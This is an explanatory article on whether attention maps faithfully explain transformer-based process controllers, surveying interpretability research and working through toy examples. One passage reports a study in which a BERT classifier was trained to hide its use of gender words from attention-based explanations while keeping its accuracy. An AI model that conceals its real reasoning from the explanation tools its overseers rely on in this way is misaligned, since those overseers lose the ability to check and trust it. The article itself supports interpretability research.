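# Attention weights as explanations of transformer and decision-transformer controllers

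## How a transformer controller works and what an explanation of it must show

A transformer controller is a control policy built on the transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models. It takes a sequence of recent sensor readings and past actions and outputs the next action, such as a valve position or a steering angle. Each layer computes weighted averages of information from the items in that sequence, and the weights in these averages are called attention weights. Engineers can extract these weights with little computation and display them as an attention map, in which brighter cells mark larger weights. People often read such a map as an explanation of the action.

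Suppose a controller at a chemical plant recommends opening a steam valve by just under 5 percentage points. Beside the recommendation, the operator sees a heat map of the last thirty minutes of readings, with a bright band three minutes back, when the column pressure briefly rose. The operator might conclude that the pressure rise caused the recommendation, that the controller would have left the valve alone without the rise, or that a faulty pressure sensor would make the recommendation worthless. These are separate conclusions, and the operator could act on any of them. The map shows only that, somewhere in the network, one position in the sequence gave a large share of its averaging weight to another. Supporting any of the three conclusions requires knowing what the rest of the network does, and usually running an experiment.

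### From recorded trajectories to the next action

The decision transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from logs of past operation. For each time step, a log holds a state (or an observation, if the sensors measure only part of the state), an action, and a reward, which is a number scoring that step. *Decision Transformer as a Foundation Model for Partially Observable Continuous Control* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to tasks that include helicopter and aircraft control. The reward in these tasks is the negative of a quadratic cost, so straying from the target state and using the controls heavily both lower it.

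Before training, each reward gives way to a return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The log then becomes a sequence of tokens, three per time step:

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \; \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \; \ldots, \; \hat{R}_t, s_t$$

A small learned network turns each token into a vector of fixed length. All the sensor readings from one time step usually go into a single state token, so the attention weights can show whether the controller gave more weight to the state from three minutes ago or two minutes ago, but not whether it relied on pressure or temperature. In the plant example, the idea that pressure mattered came from the operator, not from the weights.

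The order within each triplet is a convention, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) places the state before the return-to-go instead. The order matters because it determines which token comes last when the model picks an action, and the last token has a privileged position.

The model sees only the most recent $K$ time steps, its context length. With $K = 30$, it has 89 tokens available when it chooses an action, since the action for the current step does not exist yet. How much of that history it needs depends partly on which demonstrator produced the training data. Zhang and colleagues discuss two kinds. One is a classical controller with a built-in state estimator, whose actions depend on every observation since the start, so no fixed window captures them fully. The other, which generated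 their training data, is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that responds only to the current observation. A decision transformer trained on data from this second kind still receives $K$ steps of history and gives each step some attention weight, because the function that produces the weights never outputs exactly zero for a token the model may read.

A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without it, the model could copy the recorded action it is supposed to predict. During training, the model predicts the action at each step in the window, and the network is adjusted to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. This objective does not favour attention weights that a person would find informative.

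At run time there is no recorded future to add up, so the user supplies a target. Suppose the user wants the total cost of an episode to stay at 50, which means a return-to-go of −50. The controller acts, the step costs 2 (a reward of −2), and the next return-to-go is −48. In general

$$\hat{R}_t = \hat{R}_{t-1} - r_{t-1}$$

and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. Some variants, among them the Autotuned Decision Transformer and Reinformer, replace the manual target with one that a second network predicts. Either way the return token works like a command and is not a measurement of the plant. A bright cell on it would point the operator back to a setting that the operator, or another network, had chosen.

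Under the update rule, the difference between two successive return tokens is the reward received in between, so a full sequence of them contains the same information as the latest target plus a list of past rewards. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue from this that the older return tokens are redundant. In the standard model of partially observed control, past observations and actions already determine the best estimate of the current state, and past rewards add nothing to it. They allow for exceptions, such as problems where rewards carry extra information about the state, or where two situations look almost alike to the sensors but earn very different rewards. Outside those cases, an ideal controller would not need to attend to old return tokens.

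Transformer controllers can also be trained in other ways. In reinforcement learning, the network's own actions generate the experience, and training favours actions that lead to a high total reward. Because the reward shapes the network during training, the input needs no return token. In imitation learning, the network copies an expert's recorded actions, again without a return token. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) examines PlanT 2.0, a driving planner trained by imitation on 500,000 driving scenes in which a rule-based expert program chose the manoeuvres. The decision transformer is similar to imitation learning, except that the return-to-go lets it tell good recorded behaviour from bad. Both imitation learners and decision transformers learn regularities in a log, which may include cues that accompanied the demonstrator's actions without prompting them.

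### Inside an attention layer

Let $x_i$ be the vector for token $i$ as it enters a layer. Three learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer scores token $j$ for token $i$ by the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, and a softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \underset{j}{\operatorname{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

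$d$ is the dimension of the query vector, and dividing by its square root keeps training stable. The causal mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for all tokens at once as $\operatorname{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. Queries and keys determine how much weight a token receives, and that weight multiplies the token's value, which is its content. An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ but not the values $v_j$.

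A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The network stacks layers, each working on the output of the one below. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers of eight heads, so it produces 64 attention matrices for every decision. Anyone who draws a single heat map must choose one of these matrices or combine them in some way.

Around the attention computation runs a residual connection, which adds the token's incoming vector to the result. If we leave aside the rescaling step called layer normalisation, the output of the attention block for token $i$ is

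$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} v_j^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $W_O^{(h)}$ is a learned matrix that maps each head's result back to the common vector format. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with a residual connection of its own.

In the usual order, the last token is the current state $s_t$, and a final output network converts that token's vector, after the last layer, into the action. A comment in the code of PyTorch's *decision transformer* reads "states predict actions". The vector for $s_t$ starts out as an encoding of the current sensor readings, and each layer adds something to it. The readings can therefore travel from the input to the valve along the residual connections without passing through any attention weight. If every attention block were deleted, the rest of the network would still compute some function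 of the current readings. No cell of the attention map represents this path, because the cell for $s_t$ attending to itself covers only the part of its content that passes through attention.

If the state instead comes before the return-to-go, the last token is the target return. The residual path then carries the target, and the current readings can reach the action only through attention. Two controllers with similar attention maps could therefore depend on the current readings through quite different routes.

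The best measurements of the residual path's contribution come from text models. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) estimated what share of a token's updated vector came from other tokens. Going by attention weights alone, the average share was 97% in BERT-base and 96% in RoBERTa-base. When the analysis used vector lengths and included the residual connection and layer normalisation, the averages fell to 19% and 16%. These numbers should not carry over unchanged to controllers, because BERT learns largely to reproduce its own input, which favours keeping each token's content intact, whereas a decision transformer has to turn a state into an action. The share based on vector lengths also varied with model size, from 37% in a very small BERT to 15% in a large one. Still, the gap between the two measurements is too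 wide to assume that attention weights account for most of what a layer outputs.

Attention weights also leave out the value vectors. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested raw attention weights and other scores on sentences where one known word determines the correct form of another, as "pictures" determines "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". It reports that raw attention weights identified the deciding word less well than random scores did, and that taking the size of the value vectors into account clearly improved the results. The model got the grammar right almost every time, so it was using the word somehow.

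Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, observe that in recurrent text models an attention weight refers to a word in its context, because the vector at each position already includes information from the surrounding words. The same is true of a transformer above its first layer. The vector at the position "three minutes ago" contains whatever that token picked up from earlier tokens in lower layers, so a bright cell with that label in an attention map might concern something that happened ten minutes ago.

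### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince a human, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. People tend to confuse the two. The bright band at the pressure rise is plausible because an experienced operator would have looked there too, but that isn't evidence that it is faithful.

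They illustrate the danger with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users of this system would do better at their task, since a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, yet the highlights don't show how the system reached any answer. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance can establish faithfulness. Similarly, control room operators who make better decisions with a heat map may be responding to something that merely correlates with good recommendations. The heat map could still be useful in practice, but that wouldn't show that it explains how the controller reached its recommendations.

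Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a set of claims about which inputs mattered more than others. To test these claims, one can erase the highest-scoring inputs and check that the output changes, or keep only those inputs and check that it does not. They also point out that all such maps assume inputs contribute independently. This assumption routinely fails in plants. If two sensors measure the same pressure, erasing either one may not change the action, although erasing both would.

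In their view, any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs, so a method should be judged by how faithful it is for a particular model and range of inputs. This is a sensible standard for controllers as well. A map that is reliable in steady operation but misleading during upsets would be worth having, provided the operator knew when to trust it.

In 2019, language researchers disputed whether attention weights meet any such standard. Tutek and Šnajder trace the dispute to a single assumption, that the weight on a word faithfully measures that word's importance for the decision. For a controller, this assumption merges three questions that have different answers.

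One question is which positions the network moved information from, and with what weight. Attention weights are relevant to this routing question. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define the "contribution" that a weight expresses as how strongly information from an input flows into the output token, and they explicitly distinguish it from the input's causal impact.

An explanation must also show dependence, meaning whether the action relied on a given input. A network can encode information that has little effect on what it does. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes two robot policies that follow spoken-style instructions, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The object named in the instruction could still be decoded from the policies' internal activations, but the instruction tokens contributed relatively weakly to the action, as measured by combining attention weights with value vectors. That measure is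 closer to routing than to dependence, so it doesn't establish how much the action would have changed under a different instruction.

The remaining question, often the one an operator wants answered, is the counterfactual one of what would have had to be different for the controller to act differently. The answer might be "a pressure 0.2 bar lower", which no set of weights between 0 and 1 can express. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, notes that such explanations are under-represented in the field. The counterfactual question overlaps with dependence when the change under study is the removal of an input, and some researchers use "counterfactual" for both. The two questions have different answers in the case of the duplicated pressure sensor, where the controller may well use both readings even though changing either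 one alone does not alter the valve.

### Interventions

Only the routing question can be answered by looking. The other two need an intervention, a deliberate change followed by a comparison of actions. Four kinds recur in research on attention:

- **Removing an input:** delete a token, or the thing it describes, and run the controller again.
- **Masking attention:** block chosen tokens from being read, and let the remaining weights grow to sum to one.
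- **Zeroing a value vector:** leave every attention weight in place and set one token's content to zero.
- **Replacing attention weights:** leave the values in place and impose other weights, for instance equal ones.

A toy calculation shows how much their results can differ. The controller has one layer and one head, every vector is a single number, and the output is the valve move in percentage points. The residual connection carries the number 4 from the current state token. That token's attention weights and the values they multiply are as follows.

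| Token | Attention weight | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| State three minutes ago | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Current state | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Return-to-go | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 |

The valve move is 4 + 0.68 = 4.68. The attention map shows one bright cell, for the token three minutes back, but that token contributes only 0.08 to the move. Zeroing the token's value changes the move to 4.60, a difference too small for the operator to notice. Masking the token instead raises the weights on the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, and the move becomes 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 7. Giving all three tokens equal weights makes the move 6.7.

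The content of the state from three minutes ago hardly affected the action, but its presence mattered a good deal because it took weight that would otherwise have gone to tokens with larger values. A token can influence an action through its key, by competing for weight, as well as through its value. Both results are correct, and reporting only one would mislead.

In this one-layer example, deleting the old state from the input would have the same effect as masking it. In a deeper network the effects can differ, because other tokens may have read the old state in lower layers and passed its content on. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* supports zeroing values instead by noting that changing an input also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern being studied. This is a good reason to zero values when studying how information mixes within a layer, but not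 when studying the plant, where a different pressure reading would also change the queries and keys.

Researchers on robot policies have begun to choose edits that suit the question they are asking. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks attention from the action positions to all language tokens, or to all image tokens, to measure how far the generated action depends on each source. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, use masking and value zeroing to test whether a robot needs to read a token at all. They also replace the token's value with one from another observation to test whether wrong content does harm. A controller might manage without a token but fail when the token is misleading.

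The comparison also needs a measure of an edit's effect. Zheng and colleagues record both how far an edit shifts the planned actions and whether the robot still completes its task. These measures can give different results because a feedback controller can correct its errors. If it opens a valve slightly too far, it receives a new reading a moment later and can adjust. An edit may therefore change every action without changing the outcome of the episode.

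## Swapping attention weights without changing the output

Replacing a trained model's attention weights with very different ones sometimes leaves its output the same. If a controller would have chosen the same valve position under another attention map, it is hard to see how the original map explains the choice. This argument started a dispute among text-classification researchers in 2019, and much of that dispute depends on arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

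A controller with one attention head and no residual connection might compute its action as the weighted average of three readings with values 2, 4 and 6. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the action is 0.2 + 3.2 + 0.6 = 4.0. With weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, it is also 1 + 0 + 3 = 4.0. An operator would credit the middle reading with the action after seeing the first attention map, but would rule it out after seeing the second.

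Removing readings gives an equally odd result. If we start from the first set of weights, delete the middle reading and rescale the other two weights so that they sum to one, each becomes 0.5 and the action stays at 4.0. If we delete the first reading instead, the action becomes 4.22. The reading with eight times the weight turns out to be the one that makes no difference. In general, removing reading $i$ and rescaling changes the action by

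$$\alpha_i\,(\bar{v}_{-i} - v_i)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the reading's weight, $v_i$ its value and $\bar{v}_{-i}$ the weighted average of the readings that remain. The middle reading equals the average of its neighbours, so its large weight multiplies zero.

### The search for alternative weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent text models. In these models, a network processes the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, one attention layer takes a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. There is no residual path around the attention layer, so the prediction depends on the words only through the weighted average. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, identifying diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage.

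Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as the word's input changes while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement with gradients was around 0.4 on short film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Agreement with leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across the tasks.

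Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words, which could lower τ because they are ranked arbitrarily. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on nearly every task. Attention's agreement with gradients also rose to about 0.7 on the film reviews and the newsgroup posts when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that encodes each word separately. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from words mixing before they reach the attention layer. Tokens in a transformer controller also mix before they reach any attention layer after the first.

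The other expectation was that changing the weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in output. For many texts the change was tiny, even though one word had held most of the attention. They then used an optimiser to find weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference in weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no words. For many texts the search found weights close to that maximum difference. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative ones on "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with both.

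Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention to other words changed the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis. In the formula above, such words have values far from the average of the rest, so changing their weights changes the output.

### Removing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran the removal test on text classifiers with five or ten classes. They set an item's attention weight to zero and rescaled the others, because otherwise the average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Their main models compute attention over sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Across four datasets, in about 8% to 12% of cases, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the predicted class but removing a random one did not. The reverse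 happened much less often, so the weights carried some information. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the class.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, in the order given by different rankings, until the class changed. If attention ranked importance well, removing the most attended items first should have changed the class quickly. But in 10 of the 16 models that mixed words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. Often the class changed only after most of the items had been removed. In models that did not mix words first, far fewer removals were enough, and attention did about as well as gradients, which is the same pattern that Jain and Wallace found.

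Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted words from the text instead of from the attention layer, and included BERT among their encoders. Deleting the most attended word changed the predicted class in 5.4% of cases with dot-product attention, the kind transformers use, and in 8.4% with an older variant. Choosing the word by attention weight times gradient raised these figures to 8.2% and 11.7%. Even this better ranking left around nine in ten predictions unchanged, so poor ranking by attention weights does not fully explain the low figures. Texts also repeat their evidence. A review that calls a film dull in one sentence will probably call it boring in the next, so deleting one word can leave enough evidence for the same prediction.

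Sensor histories are even more repetitive, since the column pressure three minutes ago is usually close to the pressure two minutes ago. A removal test on a controller therefore needs a comparison, such as removing a random reading or a whole stretch of readings.

Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a reading raises or lowers the action. In the three-reading example, the first and third readings both have a weight of 0.1 and their cells look identical, but removing the first raises the action to 4.22 and removing the third lowers it to 3.78. If the action is how far to open a valve, the weights don't show which reading pushed toward opening it and which toward keeping it shut. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checked for this problem on text and image tasks by removing the feature an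 explanation ranked highest and seeing whether the model's confidence fell. If confidence rose, the feature had been working against the prediction. Raw attention weights did worst among the nine explanation methods tested.

### Weights that the model would never produce

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the swaps. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained attention layer would produce them. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single number, and its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could offer one explanation among several, in which case finding another would not refute it.

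Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed checks that take into account how the model works. The simplest is to retrain the same model with equal weights on every word. If it performs as well, the task does not need attention, and there is nothing for the weights to explain. On the two news datasets, equal weights lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets as unsuitable for the debate. Another check is to train the same model from several random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs, so an optimiser finding very different weights for those patients is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

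They also trained adversaries, complete models that each used a single set of parameters to match the original model's outputs on all training texts while keeping their attention weights as far from the original's as possible. On each of the four remaining datasets, an adversary reached an average divergence above 0.4 while its F1 score stayed level with the original's. Pushing the weights further apart usually changed the outputs more than it had in the text-by-text search, though on the short film reviews it changed them almost not at all.

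The last check used attention weights as guides for a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original design, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
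| Simple model, original's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple model on every dataset. The adversary's weights hurt it on both sets of reviews but not on Anaemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original. Learned attention weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that the original model relied on those words, because the guide test measures how well a different model does with the weights.

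Tutek and Šnajder reproduced the adversary experiment and found it hard to interpret. An adversary that must copy the original model's outputs also copies its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the text. A large divergence from the original weights could mean that the new weights are a bad explanation or another good one. They count it in favour of attention when swapping the weights changes the output, because fewer attention maps are then compatible with the prediction.

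The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, analysing attention does not reveal how its inputs and outputs relate, and they trained adversarial models that did this. They objected that Jain and Wallace had made it look easier than it is. Researchers can even train a model to hide which features it uses. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT classifier that used gender words to tell surgeons from other physicians. Its average attention to those words fell from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

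### Counting the maps that give the same action

In the three-reading example, the three weights must sum to one and produce an action of 4.0. These two conditions leave one degree of freedom. Any weights of the form $(a,\; 1-2a,\; a)$ work, with $a$ from 0 to 0.5, so the middle reading can receive anywhere from none to all of the attention.

When a linear head turns $n$ readings into an action of $m$ dimensions, its weights can generally move in $n - 1 - m$ independent directions without changing the action. A 30-step decision transformer has 89 tokens, so a single head whose output feeds linearly into one valve would have 87 such directions, and one driving a robot arm with seven joints would have 81. The count is higher if the readings' contributions to the action duplicate one another.

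Attention weights cannot be negative, which limits how far they can move in these directions. If the action in the example had been 5.8 instead of 4.0, only weights of the form $(a,\; 0.1-2a,\; 0.9+a)$ would work, with $a$ between 0 and 0.05, so the third reading would receive between 0.90 and 0.95 of the attention. When an action is close to the largest or smallest value that the readings allow, only a narrow range of attention weights can produce it. Weights are easiest to swap when the action is near the middle of that range, because many combinations of high and low values average out to it.

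In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed a stricter version for transformers. They asked which changes to the attention weights preserve a head's whole output vector, not just the final prediction. The rest of the network receives only that vector, so such changes cannot affect anything downstream. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

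Their proof starts from the matrix $T$, whose rows are the value vectors of all $n$ tokens after the head's output projection. Its rank cannot exceed $d_v$, the length of a value vector. When $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows of $T$ are linear combinations of others, so the attention weights can change without changing the output. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes one direction of change, which leaves at least $n - 1 - d_v$ independent directions. Because softmax weights are never exactly zero, the weights can always move a small distance in each of these directions, although that distance is nearly zero when one token holds almost all the attention.

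BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions. In a controller with value vectors of that size and 89 tokens, a head's weights could change in at least 24 independent directions without changing its output. With a context of 20 steps, or 59 tokens, the head's output would normally determine its weights. Different weights could still produce the same action, because the action has far fewer dimensions than the head's output.

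*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its weights but not how it computes them, and that the dimension of the key vectors also matters. A head can produce only weights that some query could generate from the existing keys, so the model may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights that would give the same output. This is close to a mathematical version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection.

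### From class labels to control actions

A swap test on a controller needs a tolerance, because almost any edit to the attention weights will slightly change a numerical output such as a valve position. With a text classifier, the test can simply check whether the answer changed. Serrano and Smith anticipated this problem, writing that models with other kinds of output would need their own threshold for a meaningful change.

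The tolerance should be based on the plant being controlled. If the action in the three-reading example is a valve move in percentage points, removing the first reading shifts it by 0.22, which is within a tolerance of 0.5 but not 0.1. A sensible limit might be the smallest movement the valve can make reliably, or the deviation that would put the product out of specification. A robot with several joints needs a separate limit for each, because an error of one degree at the shoulder moves the hand much further than the same error at the wrist.

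Controllers also act repeatedly, so errors too small to notice in one step can add up if feedback doesn't correct them. Suppose a tank's level rises by 0.1 centimetres a minute for each percentage point of excess valve opening, and a swap makes the valve open 0.22 points too far at every step. If nothing corrects the error, the level climbs by 1.3 centimetres an hour and by 32 centimetres in a day. If the controller closes the valve by one point for each centimetre of excess level, the level settles only 0.22 centimetres too high.

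Running the loop also shows that the swapped weights from the original test may match the original action at one step but not at the next. If the middle reading rises from 4 to 5 at the next step and the others stay the same, the original weights give an action of 4.8 and the swapped weights still give 4.0. Keeping the two controllers' actions equal would require searching for new weights at every step, and their agreement would then come from the search. The alternative is to change the part of the network that computes the weights and let it run, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with their adversaries. In control, researchers have swapped attention parameters in locomotion policies and replaced the routing in a robot policy.

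The timing of the test also matters. While a plant runs steadily, successive readings are nearly equal, and if their value vectors are too, almost any weights give the same average. Swapping the weights would then leave the output unchanged even if attention were essential during a disturbance. The test is informative when the readings differ, for instance just after the column pressure jumps.

### What a successful swap proves

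A successful swap proves that, for one input and with everything else held fixed, different attention weights can produce the same output. This refutes the explanation "the valve moved 4 points because the middle reading got 80% of the attention", since the valve would still have moved 4 points if that reading had received none.

The unchanged output does not prove that the controller ignored the middle reading. With the original weights held fixed, raising that reading's value by 1 raises the action by 0.8. With the swapped weights held fixed, the same increase has no effect. Both sets of weights produce the same current action, but they imply different responses to a change in the reading, and only the original set describes the trained controller. Removing the reading therefore suggests that it does not matter, even though changing its value has a large effect on the action. In a real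 transformer, a new reading also changes the weights, so this test has to change the input and run the whole network.

A swap can also leave the output unchanged for reasons that have little to do with the weights. If the information that determines a transformer controller's action mostly passes through the residual connections, changing the attention weights in one layer will hardly affect the action. One can check this by deleting that layer's attention block. If the action still barely changes, the swap has shown nothing specific about the attention map.

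If swapping the attention weights changes the action, the distribution of attention affected it. This does not confirm the attention map as an explanation because, as with masking, the change may come from the tokens that gained weight rather than from the highlighted one.

### A restricted form of attention

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to defend attention weights as explanations by removing the ambiguity. Brunner and colleagues had already suggested subtracting the part of the weights that doesn't affect a head's output, leaving what they called effective attention. Effective attention lacked the large peak that raw attention has on the sentence-separator marker in BERT's middle layers. However, effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

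Naim and Asher subtract less, removing only the component that changes neither the head's output nor the sum of the weights. They call the result efficient attention. In the three-reading example, that component lies along the direction (1, −2, 1). Removing it turns both the original weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the swapped weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which again gives an action of 4.0. Any two sets of weights that produce the same head output have the same efficient attention, so efficient attention is identifiable in this sense.

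They tested the idea on text classifiers like those of Wiegreffe and Pinter. Replacing the learned weights with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged on four datasets. When an adversarial model closely imitated the original, the two models' efficient attention was also similar. Many efficient weights were nearly uniform, which may help explain why equal weights do well on some of these tasks.

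Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which they consider important because people find negative shares hard to interpret. The claim is wrong, because weights of (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) in the three-reading example become roughly (−0.15, 0.33, 0.82).

Efficient attention weights can be unique and all positive without being faithful. Efficient attention gives the middle reading a weight of one third, but with the original weights fixed, raising that reading's value by 1 moves the action by 0.8. The method discards the information that distinguished the trained head from others that produce the same output. It is more useful as a check, because if two attention maps have the same efficient form, the difference between them had no effect on the head's output for that input.

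### Judging heads by intervention

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that researchers should use attention maps to generate hypotheses and test them by intervening on whole heads. The usual test sets a head's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measures the effect on the model's performance. This avoids the problem of alternative weights because it removes everything the head contributes, regardless of which weights produced it. The driving planner PlanT 2.0 has 64 heads, so testing each one once would take 64 extra runs per scene.

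They also caution that removing a head can put the network into an internal state that never occurs in normal operation, so a failure may reflect that state and not the head's usual role. One head can do several jobs. Other heads may take over when one is removed, which makes the removed head look unnecessary. Even if a head is shown to be necessary, it may not be sufficient to explain the behaviour.

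The test is also limited for an operator because it identifies a component rather than a reading. In the three-reading example, the single head produces the entire action, so setting its output to zero moves the valve command from 4.0 to 0. This confirms that the head matters but doesn't show which readings did. If the head's average output over past operation also happens to be 4.0, replacing its output with that average changes nothing, and the controller's only head appears unnecessary.

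## Attention rollout and attention flow: combining weights across layers

The earlier worked examples had one attention layer, so each weight applied to a single reading. In a deeper network, weights above the first layer apply to contents mixed from several tokens. For example, a controller might have two tokens, an old pressure reading and the current one, and two attention layers with one head each. The causal mask lets the old token read only itself, so its weights on the old and current positions are (1, 0) in both layers. The current token's weights are (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2.

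Layer 1 adds some of the old reading to the vector at the current position. When layer 2 then gives 20% of its attention to the old reading and 80% to the current position, that 80% also includes part of the old reading. An operator looking only at the map for layer 2 would see the 20% but couldn't tell how much of the old reading is in the 80%.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways of tracing attention weights back to the original inputs. In the six-layer text model they studied, raw attention was almost uniform above layer 3. They attributed this to the vectors at different positions having come to carry similar information.

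### The two algorithms

Both methods begin by averaging the attention matrices of all heads in a layer. They then average the result with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

In the example, the current token's weights become (0.3, 0.7) in layer 1 and (0.1, 0.9) in layer 2. The old token's weights stay at (1, 0). These weights label the edges of a network with one node per token at each level, from the inputs at the bottom to the final vectors at the top.

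Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of content that passes along an edge. It multiplies the weights along every path from an input to the output and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Information from the old reading can reach the final vector at the current position by two paths. It can stay at the old position in layer 1 and move to the current position in layer 2, which gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. It can also move in layer 1 and stay at the current position in layer 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The old reading's rollout score is the sum, 0.37, and the current reading gets the remaining 0.63.

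*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel et al., 2025) describes the same multiplication as a random walk. The walk starts at the output and steps down one layer at a time, moving to each position with a probability equal to its weight. An input's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that input.

Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that run through the same pipe must share its capacity. For each input, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest amount that could reach the output. The old reading's two paths can carry 0.1 and 0.3, so its score is 0.4. The current reading has one path, whose narrowest pipe has a capacity of 0.7, so its score is 0.7.

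| Score | Old reading | Current reading |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 weights alone | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The flow scores add up to more than one because the algorithm computes each input's flow separately, with the full capacity of the network available each time. An input's flow score is never below its rollout score, since the amount that rollout sends along each edge never exceeds that edge's capacity.

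Flow is also much slower. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation needed for rollout by 4 and for flow by 16.

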